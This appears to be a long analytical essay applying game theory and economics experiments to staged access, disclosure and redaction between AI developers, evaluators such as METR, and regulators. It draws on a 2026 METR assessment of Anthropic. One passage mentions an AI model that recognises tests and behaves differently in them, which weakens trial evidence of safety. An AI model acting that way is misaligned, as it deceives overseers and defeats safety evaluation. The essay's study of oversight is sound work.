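So far the first stage has been a quarter as harmful to the developer and a quarter as tempting to a punitive regulator, but these two quantities can differ. If the developer's exposure stays at 0.25 but the temptation is 0.6, the developer continues with probability 0.6 / 0.9 ≈ 0.67 instead of 0.28. If the temptation is 0.9 or more, punitive regulators act against the developer immediately, and the developer needs a belief of only 0.23.

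The best first disclosure would therefore be something that a punitive regulator would very much want but that would do the developer little harm. A serious fault that the developer has already repaired might qualify. A punitive regulator could gain publicity by exposing it, but the repair limits the harm that further scrutiny could do. A routine test of a safe model would be a poor choice because even a punitive regulator couldn't use the result against the developer.

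The same reasoning applies to evaluators. Anthropic's first tier requires its approval before an evaluator publishes, so an evaluator there can show that it is competent and keeps secrets, but not how it would use the freedom to publish. The middle tier tests this better, because the evaluator is free to publish but doesn't yet have the deepest access.

A government learning about a developer has a similar problem. If an inspector asks only for records that a developer cooperating just for show would gladly hand over, full compliance is weak evidence of how the developer will respond to requests for other records.

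### Experiments with small first steps

*Building rational cooperation* (Andreoni and Samuelson, 2006) tested how small a first stage should be. Pairs of students played a prisoner's dilemma twice. In each stage, a player could keep some tokens or give the other player three times as many. Keeping always earned a player more, but both players earned more if both gave than if both kept. The amounts a player could keep in the two stages always added up to 10 tokens. With a 4–6 split, for example, a player could keep 4 or give 12 in the first stage, and keep 6 or give 18 in the second.

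The experiment had five sessions with 22 students each. Each student played 20 such games, with a new partner each time, and a computer randomly chose how to divide the stakes between the stages. Pairs earned most when the second stage was one and a half to two times as large as the first. That first step is much bigger than the 0.25 in the two-stage game above.

The theory assumes that some people always cooperate, some never do, and many will if they think the other person probably will too. A smaller first stage makes cooperating less risky, so more people try it. But it also attracts people who cooperate only to gain trust they can exploit in the second stage. First-stage cooperation then reveals less about who will keep cooperating, while the temptation to exploit trust in the second stage grows. Once the first stage is small enough, these drawbacks outweigh the benefit of lower risk.

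In *Starting Small* (Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson, 2016 working paper; 2019 journal article), players divided the stakes themselves. Each player proposed a division, and the computer picked one of the two. Two sessions had 20 games and a third had 40, again with 22 students in each session.

Most players did not start small at first. In the first six games of the shorter sessions, 61% of players on average chose a larger first stage and 36% a smaller one. In the last six games, 54% started small and 36% started large. In the longer session, the share starting small rose from 45% to 64%. Over the last ten games of the shorter sessions, pairs earned about 10% more than when the computer had chosen the stage sizes.

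Part of this gain came from better choices, but pairs also seemed to cooperate more under the same division of the stakes when a player, rather than the computer, had chosen it. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that a sensible proposal signals an intention to cooperate. But when a player chose an extreme division, leaving 80% of the stakes for the second stage, pairs earned less than when the computer imposed it, though the evidence for this is weaker. For staged access, this is a slight reason to let the parties negotiate their own steps. It also suggests that a developer should be wary of an inspector who proposes a trivial first visit followed by full access.

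Other experiments concern coordination, where nobody gains by cheating but everyone worries that somebody else won't do their part. *One Step at a Time* (Ye, Asher and colleagues, 2020) studied a weakest-link game, in which a group's success depends on its least cooperative member. Hua and Watson report that groups cooperated more when the experimenters started the stakes low and raised them gradually. A developer facing several regulators has a similar problem, since one regulator can undo the benefit of the others' restraint. Small early stages might let the regulators see each other hold back before much is at stake.

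### When gradual steps cost more than they gained

In most of this work, researchers compared one gradual schedule with another. Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2021), in *Building trust*, asked whether people are better off when small steps are available at all. A sender could offer no, low, medium or high trust, and a receiver could honour the trust or default. In the all-or-nothing version, the sender could offer only high trust or none. In the baseline game, honoured high trust paid the sender 56 and the receiver 42. If the receiver defaulted on high trust, the sender got 0 and the receiver got 80. With no trust, the sender got 24 and the receiver got 15.

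The experiment had 684 students in 48 sessions in Vienna and Konstanz. After each round a pair had a 75% chance of playing another, so relationships lasted four rounds on average. One of the eight receivers in each session was a computer that always honoured trust. In one pair of treatments, three more receivers were computers that always defaulted, and the students knew this. Kartal and colleagues measured joint earnings on a scale from 0 (no trust) to 1 (full cooperation).

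| Version of the game | Small steps available | All or nothing | Better for joint earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.33 | 0.46 | All or nothing |
| Larger losses from default | 0.27 | 0.31 | No clear difference |
| Smaller gains from trust | 0.38 | 0.38 | No clear difference |
| Smaller gains, and three receivers who always default | 0.13 | 0.01 | Small steps |

Small steps clearly helped only where distrust was worst. With three known defaulters, many senders were unwilling to risk high trust, while low trust let some pairs get started. Even then, they achieved only 13% of the possible gains. In the baseline game, many senders would have offered high trust if it had been the only kind available. When they could choose, 67% began with low trust, and their pairs lost what they could have earned from high trust in the meantime.

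Some receivers honoured low trust in the hope of exploiting more trust later, like the punitive regulator who waits. In the baseline game's equilibrium, a purely selfish receiver does this about 27% of the time in the first round. The student receivers were kinder, and 59% of them honoured low trust in the first round, but only 29% honoured medium trust and 24% high trust. Kartal and colleagues also found that receivers tended to be more trustworthy in the all-or-nothing game.

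A developer and a regulator that trust each other fairly well may therefore lose by starting small, because faults in whatever the inspector can't see go unrepaired during a shallow first stage. Kartal and colleagues make a similar point about microcredit, where lenders begin with loans that may be too small to help the borrower. But if the parties badly distrust each other, a small step may be the only one either will take.

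The participants were students who earned about €33 each, so the experiments can't show how much trust a company and a government will achieve. Theory alone left open whether people would find the right first step without practice. Across the experiments, they often failed to, and developers and regulators get very little practice.

### A small stage to learn about the product

A first stage can also help people learn about an AI system, without testing anyone's intentions. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model a developer that can release an algorithm to everyone immediately or try it on a limited number of users first. Nobody knows how much the algorithm will harm people who don't use it, and the developer is more optimistic about this than society is.

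A trial on more users is more likely to reveal the harm. Write N for the population and κ for the number of users that guarantees an answer. A trial on μ users, where μ is below κ, succeeds with probability (μ/κ)^α, where α is below 1. The best size for a trial is

μ = κ × (αΛN/κ)^(1/(1 − α)),

up to a maximum of κ. Here Λ compares the expected benefit of deciding later with better information against the expected net harm of letting one more person use the algorithm now.

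In an invented example with 100 million people, κ is 10 million and α is 0.5. A developer with Λ = 0.1 would run a trial on 2.5 million people, with a 50% chance of learning the answer. Society might have Λ = 0.04, because it is less optimistic and counts harm that the developer ignores. It would prefer a trial on 400,000 people, with a 20% chance of learning the answer.

Making developers pay for the damage they cause would fix this if everyone had the same beliefs. But an optimistic developer expects to pay little, so it still releases too much. The government could correct for the optimism by taxing expected harm in advance, but it would need to know what the developer believes, and developers would pretend to be pessimistic to lower the tax. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the best policy has two stages and doesn't require the regulator to know the developer's beliefs. The regulator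 first either permits release or requires a limited trial, then uses the results to approve a wider release or order a withdrawal. They point out that more than 50 financial regulators already use "sandboxes", in which firms try out products on a limited number of customers.

This model assumes that trial results are public, that the developer can't manipulate them, and that the regulator acts for society as a whole. Those assumptions leave out the main difficulties of staged access. They also explain why a tiny first stage can work well here but badly in the game with a punitive regulator. When α is close to 0, a handful of users is almost enough to reveal the harm, because an ordinary product doesn't fake good behaviour in a trial to get released. An AI model that recognises tests and behaves differently in them is more like the punitive regulator, so a trial that showed no harm would be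 weaker evidence of safety.

The two-stage policy also depends on being able to undo a release, since Guerreiro and colleagues assume that withdrawing the algorithm ends the harm. If a developer has published a model's weights and thousands of people have copies, a regulator can't withdraw the model, so the trial has to be thorough and take place before the release.

### When capabilities change faster than trust

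AI developers may replace their models before staged access is complete. METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 in October 2025 and got employee-level access a year later, by which time the company had moved on to its Mythos and Fable models. If reviewers examine a different system at each stage, it is unclear how much their combined findings show.

What the parties learn about each other stays current longer than what they learn about a system. An evaluator that kept information about one model confidential will probably do the same for the next. Anthropic's willingness to show METR unredacted drafts in 2025 was evidence about the company as well as about Opus 4.

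Even this kind of evidence can weaken as models become more capable and dangerous, because the stakes rise and past good conduct becomes a less reliable guide to future conduct. Suppose the full-access stage of the two-stage game becomes twice as valuable to everyone while the first stage stays the same. A punitive regulator then has twice as much to gain by waiting, and the developer can go on to full access only 14% of the time instead of 28%.

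Shorter stages help inspectors see each system while it is still in use, but they don't reveal a patient cheat any sooner. With δ = 0.9, a punitive regulator that gains nothing while it waits strikes immediately only if the next stage is at most about 11% more tempting than the current one. At that pace, going from a quarter of full access to full access takes 14 increases, or seven years if each stage lasts six months. With three-month stages, δ per stage rises to about 0.95 and the permitted increase falls to about 5%, so the process takes 27 increases and still nearly seven years.

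Few developers or governments would wait that long, so most have to accept some risk that the other side is still waiting to cheat. Stages also can't be too short, because an inspector rushed through four shallow stages may learn less than in one thorough stage.

The parties could instead tie access to capability, so that a developer lets inspectors look more deeply whenever a model passes an agreed threshold, such as the ability to carry out a certain kind of cyberattack. Inspection would then deepen as models become more dangerous. But a developer that tests its own models could test less thoroughly to stay below the threshold, so someone else would have to run or check the tests. A model might also pass the threshold during training, weeks before anyone measures it.

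An automatic trigger also removes one reason for inspectors and regulators to behave well, because access that deepens whenever a model improves no longer depends on how they behaved in the previous stage. A developer could limit this problem by using capability to decide which systems an inspector examines and how thoroughly, and past conduct to decide who does the examining and what they may publish. The developer would need more than one acceptable inspector. Otherwise, if it stopped trusting its only inspector, it would have to readmit them or leave its most dangerous model unexamined.

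## What goes wrong without common knowledge

Even after several stages without incident, a developer and a regulator who are both willing to keep an agreement may still hold back, because neither is sure that the other is relying on it. Each will act only if it expects the other to act, so each must also believe that the other expects it to act.

### The electronic mail game

In *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989), Ariel Rubinstein showed that a small doubt can stop two willing parties from acting together. Only one of the two players can see whether conditions are right for joint action. When they are, the players' computers exchange confirmations, which occasionally get lost.

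Suppose a developer's board has to approve an access agreement, and the regulator thinks there is a 50% chance it will. If the board approves, each side gains 4 when both keep the agreement, and a side that keeps it when the other doesn't loses 6. A side that doesn't keep it gets 0. Each side therefore needs to be more than 60% confident that the other will keep the agreement, as in the opening game. If the board refuses, the developer stays closed.

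When the board approves, the developer's computer automatically sends a message. The regulator's computer confirms it, the developer's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 10% chance of going missing, and the exchange stops when one does. The doubt then spreads as follows:

1. A regulator that receives nothing thinks the board probably refused. The chance that it approved and the message went missing is 0.05 / 0.55, or about 0.09, so the regulator doesn't keep the agreement.
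2. A developer whose board approved, but which hears nothing back, considers two explanations. Its message went missing (probability 0.1), or the message arrived and the reply went missing (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). The chance that the message arrived is 0.09 / 0.19, or about 0.47. If it didn't arrive, the regulator won't act, so the developer's confidence is at most 0.47 and it stays closed.
3. A regulator that received the message and confirmed it, but hears nothing more, does the same sum. There is only a 0.47 chance that its confirmation arrived, and without it the developer stays closed. So the regulator doesn't act either.
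4. A developer that received the confirmation and answered it is now unsure whether its answer arrived. If it didn't, the regulator is in the position just described and won't act.

The same reasoning applies after any number of messages. There is a 35% chance that the first ten all arrive. Both sides then know that the board approved, know that the other knows, and so on for several more levels, but they still do nothing.

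A more reliable network wouldn't help. If ε is the chance of losing a message, a sender who hears nothing puts the chance that its message arrived at (1 − ε) / (2 − ε), which is below one half for any ε above zero. If one message in a thousand is lost, that chance is 0.4997. Reducing the loss from keeping the agreement alone would help. If that loss falls from 6 to 3, the threshold falls to 3/7, or about 0.43, and a developer that has sent one message and heard nothing can reasonably go ahead.

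Rubinstein didn't expect people to behave like this. In their textbook *A Course in Game Theory* (1994), he and Martin Osborne found it hard to imagine that someone whose screen showed 17 messages would still refuse to act, at least when the loss was only slightly larger than the gain and messages rarely went missing.

### When to stop confirming

The endless confirmations are part of the problem, because when a reply is always due, a missing one always means that a message was lost. In *Coordinated Action in the Electronic Mail Game* (2001), Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson instead let players choose whether to communicate, although communicating lowers their payoffs. This version of the game has equilibria in which the players act together after a short exchange.

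Suppose the developer and regulator both expect a single message and no reply. After sending it, the developer puts the chance that it arrived at 0.9, and silence doesn't lower that estimate because no reply was expected. This is well above the 0.6 the developer needs, so it opens access. A regulator that gets the message knows the developer will open access, so it keeps its side of the agreement too.

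They could also agree that the developer will send one message and the regulator will send one reply. The developer then opens only if it receives the reply, and the regulator acts after sending the reply, with 90% confidence that it arrived. The table shows what each arrangement is worth when the board has approved.

| Arrangement | Both act | One side acts alone | Worth to developer | Worth to regulator |
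|---|---|---|---|---|
| One message | 90% | Developer, 10% | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| One message and one reply | 81% | Regulator, 9% | 3.24 | 2.7 |

The reply makes joint action less likely, but it protects the developer. Whoever sends the last message bears the risk that it gets lost, and the reply moves that risk to the regulator. A developer and a regulator could therefore disagree about how many confirmations to send even if they agree about everything else.

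The bad outcome is still possible when messages are voluntary, because if each side expects the other to ignore the exchange, both are right to ignore it. Both sides need to understand beforehand which message is final. A countersigned contract usually provides that understanding, since nobody expects a third signature.

### Common p-belief

Real parties almost never have common knowledge in the strict sense, because there is always a chance that someone missed the announcement. In *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (1989), Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a weaker condition that is usually good enough. A fact is common p-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone believes it to that degree, and so on without end.

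To check for common p-belief in a fact, it is enough to find an event that, whenever it happens, makes everyone believe with probability at least p both that it has happened and that the fact is true. Suppose the developer and regulator sign the terms at a public meeting, and each has a 5% chance of not taking in what the terms say. A party that did take them in is 95% confident that the other did too. The terms are then common 0.95-belief, and keeping the agreement is worth 4 × 0.95 − 6 × 0.05 = 3.5.

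In the email game, the board's approval never becomes common belief at any level above 0.47, because however many messages arrive, the sender of the last one remains too unsure that it was received. A three-line statement read aloud to both parties together can do more to establish common belief than a long private correspondence.

Adding parties makes the condition harder to meet. Suppose an agreement needs every party to keep it, and each independently has a 95% chance of having understood it. In a group of ten, a member can be 63% confident that the other nine all understood it. In a group of eleven, that confidence drops to just under 60% and the agreement fails. This is one reason to keep the terms short and hard to misread when many regulators have to follow them.

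### Slightly different information

So far we have assumed that the parties agree on what each stands to gain and lose. In practice, a company's lawyers and a government's lawyers will estimate these payoffs slightly differently. Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme studied such differences in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (1993), where each player sees the payoffs with a small private error. They found that these errors can leave only one outcome in a game that would otherwise have two.

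Let keeping the agreement be worth θ to each side if both keep it, and θ − 10 to a side that keeps it alone. With θ = 4, these payoffs are the familiar 4 and −6. If both sides knew that θ was 4, both keeping the agreement and both abandoning it would be equilibria.

Now suppose each side has only its own close estimate of θ. A side whose estimate is below 0 won't keep the agreement whatever the other does. A side whose estimate is just above 0 thinks the other's is about equally likely to be higher or lower, so it has a roughly 50% chance of being the only one to keep the agreement. Keeping it is then worth about −5, so this side refuses too. That leads sides with slightly higher estimates to refuse, and so on up to an estimate of 5, where a 50% chance of keeping the agreement alone is just acceptable. By the same reasoning, willingness to keep the agreement spreads down from 10, above which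 a side would keep it whatever the other did.

The dividing line is therefore 5, however small the errors are, and at θ = 4 both sides abandon an agreement that would benefit each of them. In a two-sided game like this one, they keep the agreement only if the gain from mutual restraint is larger than the loss from being let down. In the opening game the gain is 4 and the loss is 6, so reducing the loss below 4 would preserve the agreement, but making private estimates more precise would not.

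Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin applied the idea to large groups in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (1998). Speculators profit from attacking a currency only if enough of them attack, and small private differences in what they know produce a single tipping point that depends on how strong the economy is. A precise enough public announcement can make more than one outcome possible again, because all the speculators can then react to the same number. They may find it easier to coordinate on either attacking the currency or leaving it alone.

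### How people behave in experiments

People are less strict than Rubinstein's players, but they care about the difference between knowing something and knowing it in common. Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker tested this in *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014). Participants played merchants who could work alone for a guaranteed profit or try to work with a partner for a higher one, which they received only if the partner also chose to work together.

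The experimenters varied how the merchants heard about the higher profit. When participants knew about it but didn't know whether their partner did, about 15% tried to work together. When a messenger had also told them that their partner knew, around half did. When a loudspeaker announced it to everyone, about 85% did. By Rubinstein's reasoning, the messenger should have made very little difference. The share was in fact well above 15%, but about half of the participants still worked alone, although both partners knew what they could gain.

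Frank Heinemann, Rosemarie Nagel and Peter Ockenfels tested the currency-attack model in *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004). Players in groups of 15 chose between a safe payment of 20 or 50 units, depending on the round, and an attack that paid only if enough players joined it. The higher a randomly drawn number was, the more a successful attack paid and the fewer players it needed. In some sessions everyone saw the number, while in others each player saw a private figure within 10 units of it.

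Players in both kinds of session attacked once the number they saw was high enough. Those with the public number attacked at somewhat lower values, but Heinemann and colleagues describe the differences as small, and they could predict the tipping point about as well in both conditions. Both experiments used simple, clearly stated payoffs, and it is hard to say how large the effect would be for officials who disagree about what a report means.

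### Publishing the terms and publishing the findings

Joint action by others can help or hurt a developer. If a regulator publishes the terms on which it will use findings, the developer knows that other developers have read them too, and that the regulator would lose credibility with all of them if it broke its word. Publishing the findings themselves similarly helps critics act together.

Suppose five attorneys general have each received a private letter about a serious fault. None wants to sue alone, so each will sue only if more than 60% sure that at least one other will. If each thinks there is a 20% chance that any given colleague got the letter, the chance that at least one of the other four did is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%, so nobody sues even though all five have the letter. If the evaluator then publishes the letter, each is almost certain that the others have read it, and all five may sue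 in the same week without learning anything new about the fault.

A developer would therefore like the terms to be public and the findings private. But evaluators rely on the threat of bad publicity to deter developers, and secret findings remove that threat. One compromise is to publish the terms at the start, along with a release date for the findings that leaves time for repairs. Critics could still pressure the developer together on that date, but the developer would have had a fair chance to fix the fault.

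A public report can also mislead people who already have good information of their own. In *Social Value of Public Information* (2002), Morris and Shin consider people who want to judge a situation correctly but also want their judgement to match everyone else's. These people rely too heavily on a public report because they know others have read it, so the report's errors affect everyone at once.

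Let r be the weight people put on matching others, and measure the precision of a source by one divided by the variance of its errors. With private information of precision 1, r = 0.75 and a public report of precision α, the average squared error of people's judgements is

(α + 0.0625) / (α + 0.25)².

With no report, the error is 1. A vague report (α = 0.1) raises it to 1.33, and a report as precise as people's own information (α = 1) lowers it to 0.68. At α = 0.5, the error is the same as with no report.

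Lars Svensson replied in 2006 that the model favours transparency. He pointed out that making a public report slightly more precise can do harm only if private information is more than eight times as precise as the report, which he thought unlikely, and that a report at least as precise as private information is always better than none. His reply is convincing when applied to most readers of an evaluator's report, who know very little about what goes on inside an AI company, but less so for researchers at rival developers, who may know a good deal. The model also counts only accuracy as a benefit, but a developer and a regulator also gain from coordination itself.

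### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic's treatment of a METR assessment shows how one of these kinds of knowledge can exist without another. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examined how much faster the company was improving its models and how much of the change was due to AI.

The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), an unsigned summary of the assessment. The staff saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute (the processing power used in training), measures of algorithmic efficiency, spending on AI agents, and forecasts for a future model. They also held about 15 wide-ranging interviews that excluded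 particularly sensitive topics. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, METR calls the access unprecedented and says that two of Anthropic's best-informed researchers met its team frequently. It also says that in a few cases Anthropic judged relevant information too sensitive to share.

METR's main public measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. By this measure, growth since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had previously estimated 1.7 in the documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased Anthropic models. The result depends quite heavily on such choices. Bot Mutiny reports that other analyses of the data gave between 1.1 and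 2.9, and that including models from all developers gave 1.4.

METR's overall estimate was a rough doubling, and it covers only well-specified tasks. METR guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration. On a simple reading, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates in informal Slack polls, saying that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive on average, double what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because one person's faster work doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

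METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident about this because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information.

METR, which had seen a private version of Anthropic's August risk report, also published a companion review of it. The *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR said that the public report understated the acceleration overall. Someone with only the public version could not have noticed this.

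### What Anthropic removed and why

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, which covered much more than the narrow categories agreed for METR's employee-level access in October. METR could state its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, as it had the right to do. It also added a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the items it couldn't discuss included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

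Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who oversees its scaling policy, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat reproduced. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check. But he said that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would disclose commercially sensitive information and help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks.

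The second reason is serious. If AI is speeding up AI research, a detailed explanation of how it does so could well speed up research elsewhere. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public later that month, and both of McCandlish's reasons would support removing much the same pages. A reader of the published version can't tell which reason mattered more for any particular redaction.

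This is also in some tension with what Anthropic had said three weeks earlier, when it announced METR's employee-level access. It explained then that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, so it would give evaluators deep access and have them share "evidence and reasoned conclusions". McCandlish pointed out that the November assessment began before that arrangement and was separate from it, but readers still received the conclusions with only a small part of the evidence.

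In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), published six weeks before the assessment, Ajeya Cotra argued against relying on evaluators in this way. She works at METR but was writing for herself. She argues that the science of loss-of-control risk is too young for auditing in the usual sense, because companies don't make standard claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for measuring the risk. An evaluator's verdict is then mostly a judgement, and other people need the evidence to form their own.

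METR's experience supports her. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. If the evidence had pointed clearly one way, readers would have lost less by taking METR's word for it.

### How readers reacted

Readers drew different conclusions from the same report. Cotra read it and Anthropic's policy as showing that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Mowshowitz, who quotes her, thought the situation grim but changed his view only slightly, because the companies had been saying similar things for months. He was more surprised that so many people were surprised. Greenblatt, for instance, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Peter Wildeford, another commentator, emphasised that the acceleration is visible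 only if one counts models that the public can't use.

Outsiders could study released models and reasonably conclude that little had changed. As a public signal, the report gave them a figure that was probably better than any they could work out alone, so Svensson's conditions seem to hold for most of them. But news reports mostly led with "twice as fast", and a reader who remembers only that misses METR's range of 1.3 to 3. Morris and Shin's warning applies to that reader, since a legislator, an investor and a reporter who all rely on the same rounded number may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

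### Who knew what

The table sorts the main facts by who had access to them after publication.

| Matter | Anthropic | METR | Readers of the public report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities improving about twice as fast | Knows | Knows METR's estimate and its basis | Know the estimate |
| Algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, forecasts | Knows | Has seen the data | Know that METR saw data it can't describe |
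| Private version of the August risk report | Knows | Has read it | Know that it exists |
| Information too sensitive for METR | Knows | Knows that Anthropic withheld some | Know that Anthropic withheld some |
| Split of compute between capabilities and safety | Knows | Began a check, which Anthropic dropped | Know that Anthropic dropped the check |

The estimate is close to common knowledge. METR published it, McCandlish said publicly that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and newspapers in several countries reported it. Both sides acknowledged that Anthropic made heavy redactions, so that is equally public. Anthropic and METR know what the redacted evidence is and, as far as outsiders can tell, nobody else does.

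A regulator reading the report knows that better evidence exists, but it doesn't know whether another regulator has already seen it. It can't easily find out, because the terms of government testing agreements are often unpublished. If it assumes that somebody better informed is dealing with the matter, it may do nothing. Several regulators could make the same assumption about each other.

### What disclosure rules repair

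Silence in a report is ambiguous in much the same way as silence in the email game. When a report doesn't mention a problem, the evaluator may have found nothing, never looked, asked and been refused, or found a problem that the developer then removed from the report. Rules that require evaluators to disclose redactions and refusals let readers tell these cases apart.

Suppose an evaluator finds a serious problem 30% of the time, and the developer removes half of those findings from the published report. If readers can't tell that anything is missing, then when a report mentions no problem, there is still about an 18% chance that the evaluator found one, or 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.7). Now suppose the evaluator has to say whether the developer redacted anything, and that developers also remove harmless trade secrets from 40% of the reports in which the evaluator found no problem. If a report mentions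 no problem and has no redactions, readers can be sure the evaluator found none. If it mentions no problem but has redactions, there is about a 35% chance that the evaluator found one, or 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.28).

Disclosing that a report was redacted is more informative when redaction rights are narrow. If developers could remove harmless material from only 10% of reports, seeing a redaction would raise the estimated chance of a hidden problem to about 68%. Sincere developers would then have reason to redact as little as possible. Under rights as broad as those in the November assessment, everyone expects redactions, so readers learn little about the reasons for them from being told only that there were some. METR's table was more useful because it also listed the subjects of the material Anthropic had removed.

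METR had asked for rules of this kind in October, proposing that developers allow private interviews with staff, prompt publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access, according to NDTV. A general rule would also protect evaluators. Bot Mutiny reports that METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. If every evaluator always had to list redactions, a developer would have less reason to treat the list as hostile or to prefer an evaluator who kept quiet. The assessment also disclosed that one member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. Readers who have to rely on an evaluator's judgement also need such disclosures.

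A list of missing evidence can't include records that the evaluator never knew existed, and it doesn't help anyone interpret the evidence that is missing. METR also found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove. A second evaluator could read the full report and say publicly whether it agreed with METR. Readers would then know whether the conclusions depend on one team's judgement, and rivals wouldn't see the details that Anthropic wants to protect.

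Mowshowitz prefers a stronger remedy and endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. He said Congress should ask for the full report and anything else the company knows. Legislators would then have the evidence, and everyone would know they had it. But other developers would see that a confidential 100-page report could end up in front of Congress, and some might decide not to let an evaluator write one.

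## How the response to findings affects later disclosure

Any regulator, not just a Congress with subpoena power, has to consider what developers will stop disclosing if it acts on a finding. Under the simplest theory of disclosure, this effect should be small, because a developer that stayed silent would look even worse than one that disclosed a problem.

### Why silence should look bad, and often doesn't

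In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why a seller may reveal even fairly bad news. Suppose each developer has tested a model for safety, and their scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100. A developer can publish its score or keep it secret, but it can't fake it. If they all kept quiet, a regulator would assume that each had the average score, 50, so every developer above 50 would publish. The regulator would then assume that the silent ones averaged 25, so those above 25 would publish too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the very worst have nothing to gain by publishing.

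Unravelling requires that disclosure costs nothing and that everyone knows the developer has a score. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers still keep back information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing what the firm will earn. His explanation was that investors can't be sure the manager has a forecast. A silent developer, similarly, may have a terrible score or may never have run the test. If a share q of developers have no score, those that have one keep it secret when it is below

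100 × √q / (1 + √q).

When half of developers have no score, the cut-off is 41. It falls to 24 when 10% have none, and is still 9 when only 1% have none. Even a small doubt about whether a result exists lets developers withhold their worst results, which are the ones an inspector most needs to see.

A drawback to disclosing has a similar effect. If every developer has a score, but publishing it brings legal trouble as bad as losing 10 points, developers who score below 20 don't publish.

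A regulator could remove Dye's doubt by making developers register each safety test before they run it, so that a missing result would be obvious. Requiring developers to publish results without also requiring tests could backfire, because a legal duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously, as Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) warn in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*.

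### The ratchet effect

Good news can be risky to disclose too. In centrally planned economies, factory managers knew that a good year would lead the planner to expect more the next year, so they held production down. *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1985) models this behaviour. In the model, only the firm knows whether its productivity is high or low. The planner sets a reward for output, sees what the firm produces, and then sets a new reward. The planner can't commit in advance to ignoring what it learns, so a productive firm may prefer to look unproductive.

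In a hypothetical example, a regulator gives AI developers 20 days to explain the cause of an incident, and one developer can do it in five. Answering early would earn the developer goodwill worth 1, but the regulator would then shorten next year's deadline to five days, and the developer would have to spend 3 to keep staff ready. If the developer values next year's payoffs at 0.9 of this year's, an early answer is worth 1 − 0.9 × 3 = −1.7, so it waits until day 20.

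In *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, Laffont and Tirole (1985) model this problem and find that no initial set of incentives gets agents of differing ability to reveal that ability fully. Many end up behaving alike. A regulator would then see several developers answer on day 20 without knowing which of them could have answered sooner.

The regulator could promise not to change the deadline, but keeping that promise would mean giving up something useful. It could also offer a larger reward for the first disclosure. Freixas and colleagues found that a planner may offer a larger reward in the first period than would make sense without a second period, to persuade the firm to show what it can do. In the AI example, the reward for an early answer would have to exceed 2.7.

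A short inquiry can also make it harder for evaluators to get more time for the next one. METR and Redwood spent six days at OpenAI on the Hugging Face inquiry, and a developer could cite that when the next team asks for six weeks. An evaluator can protect itself by publishing what it left undone, as METR and Redwood did.

### Enforcement as a repeated dilemma

*Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) describes a situation in which a firm and a regulator would both gain from cooperating, but each is tempted to exploit the other. Scholz based his example on two pollution cases in California, with partly hypothetical figures. The table gives the yearly cut in pollution, which the regulator wants, and the yearly cost to the firm.

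| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces every rule |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies in good faith | 100 tons, $2 million | 125 tons, $4 million |
| Firm evades | 50 tons, $1 million | 75 tons, $3 million |

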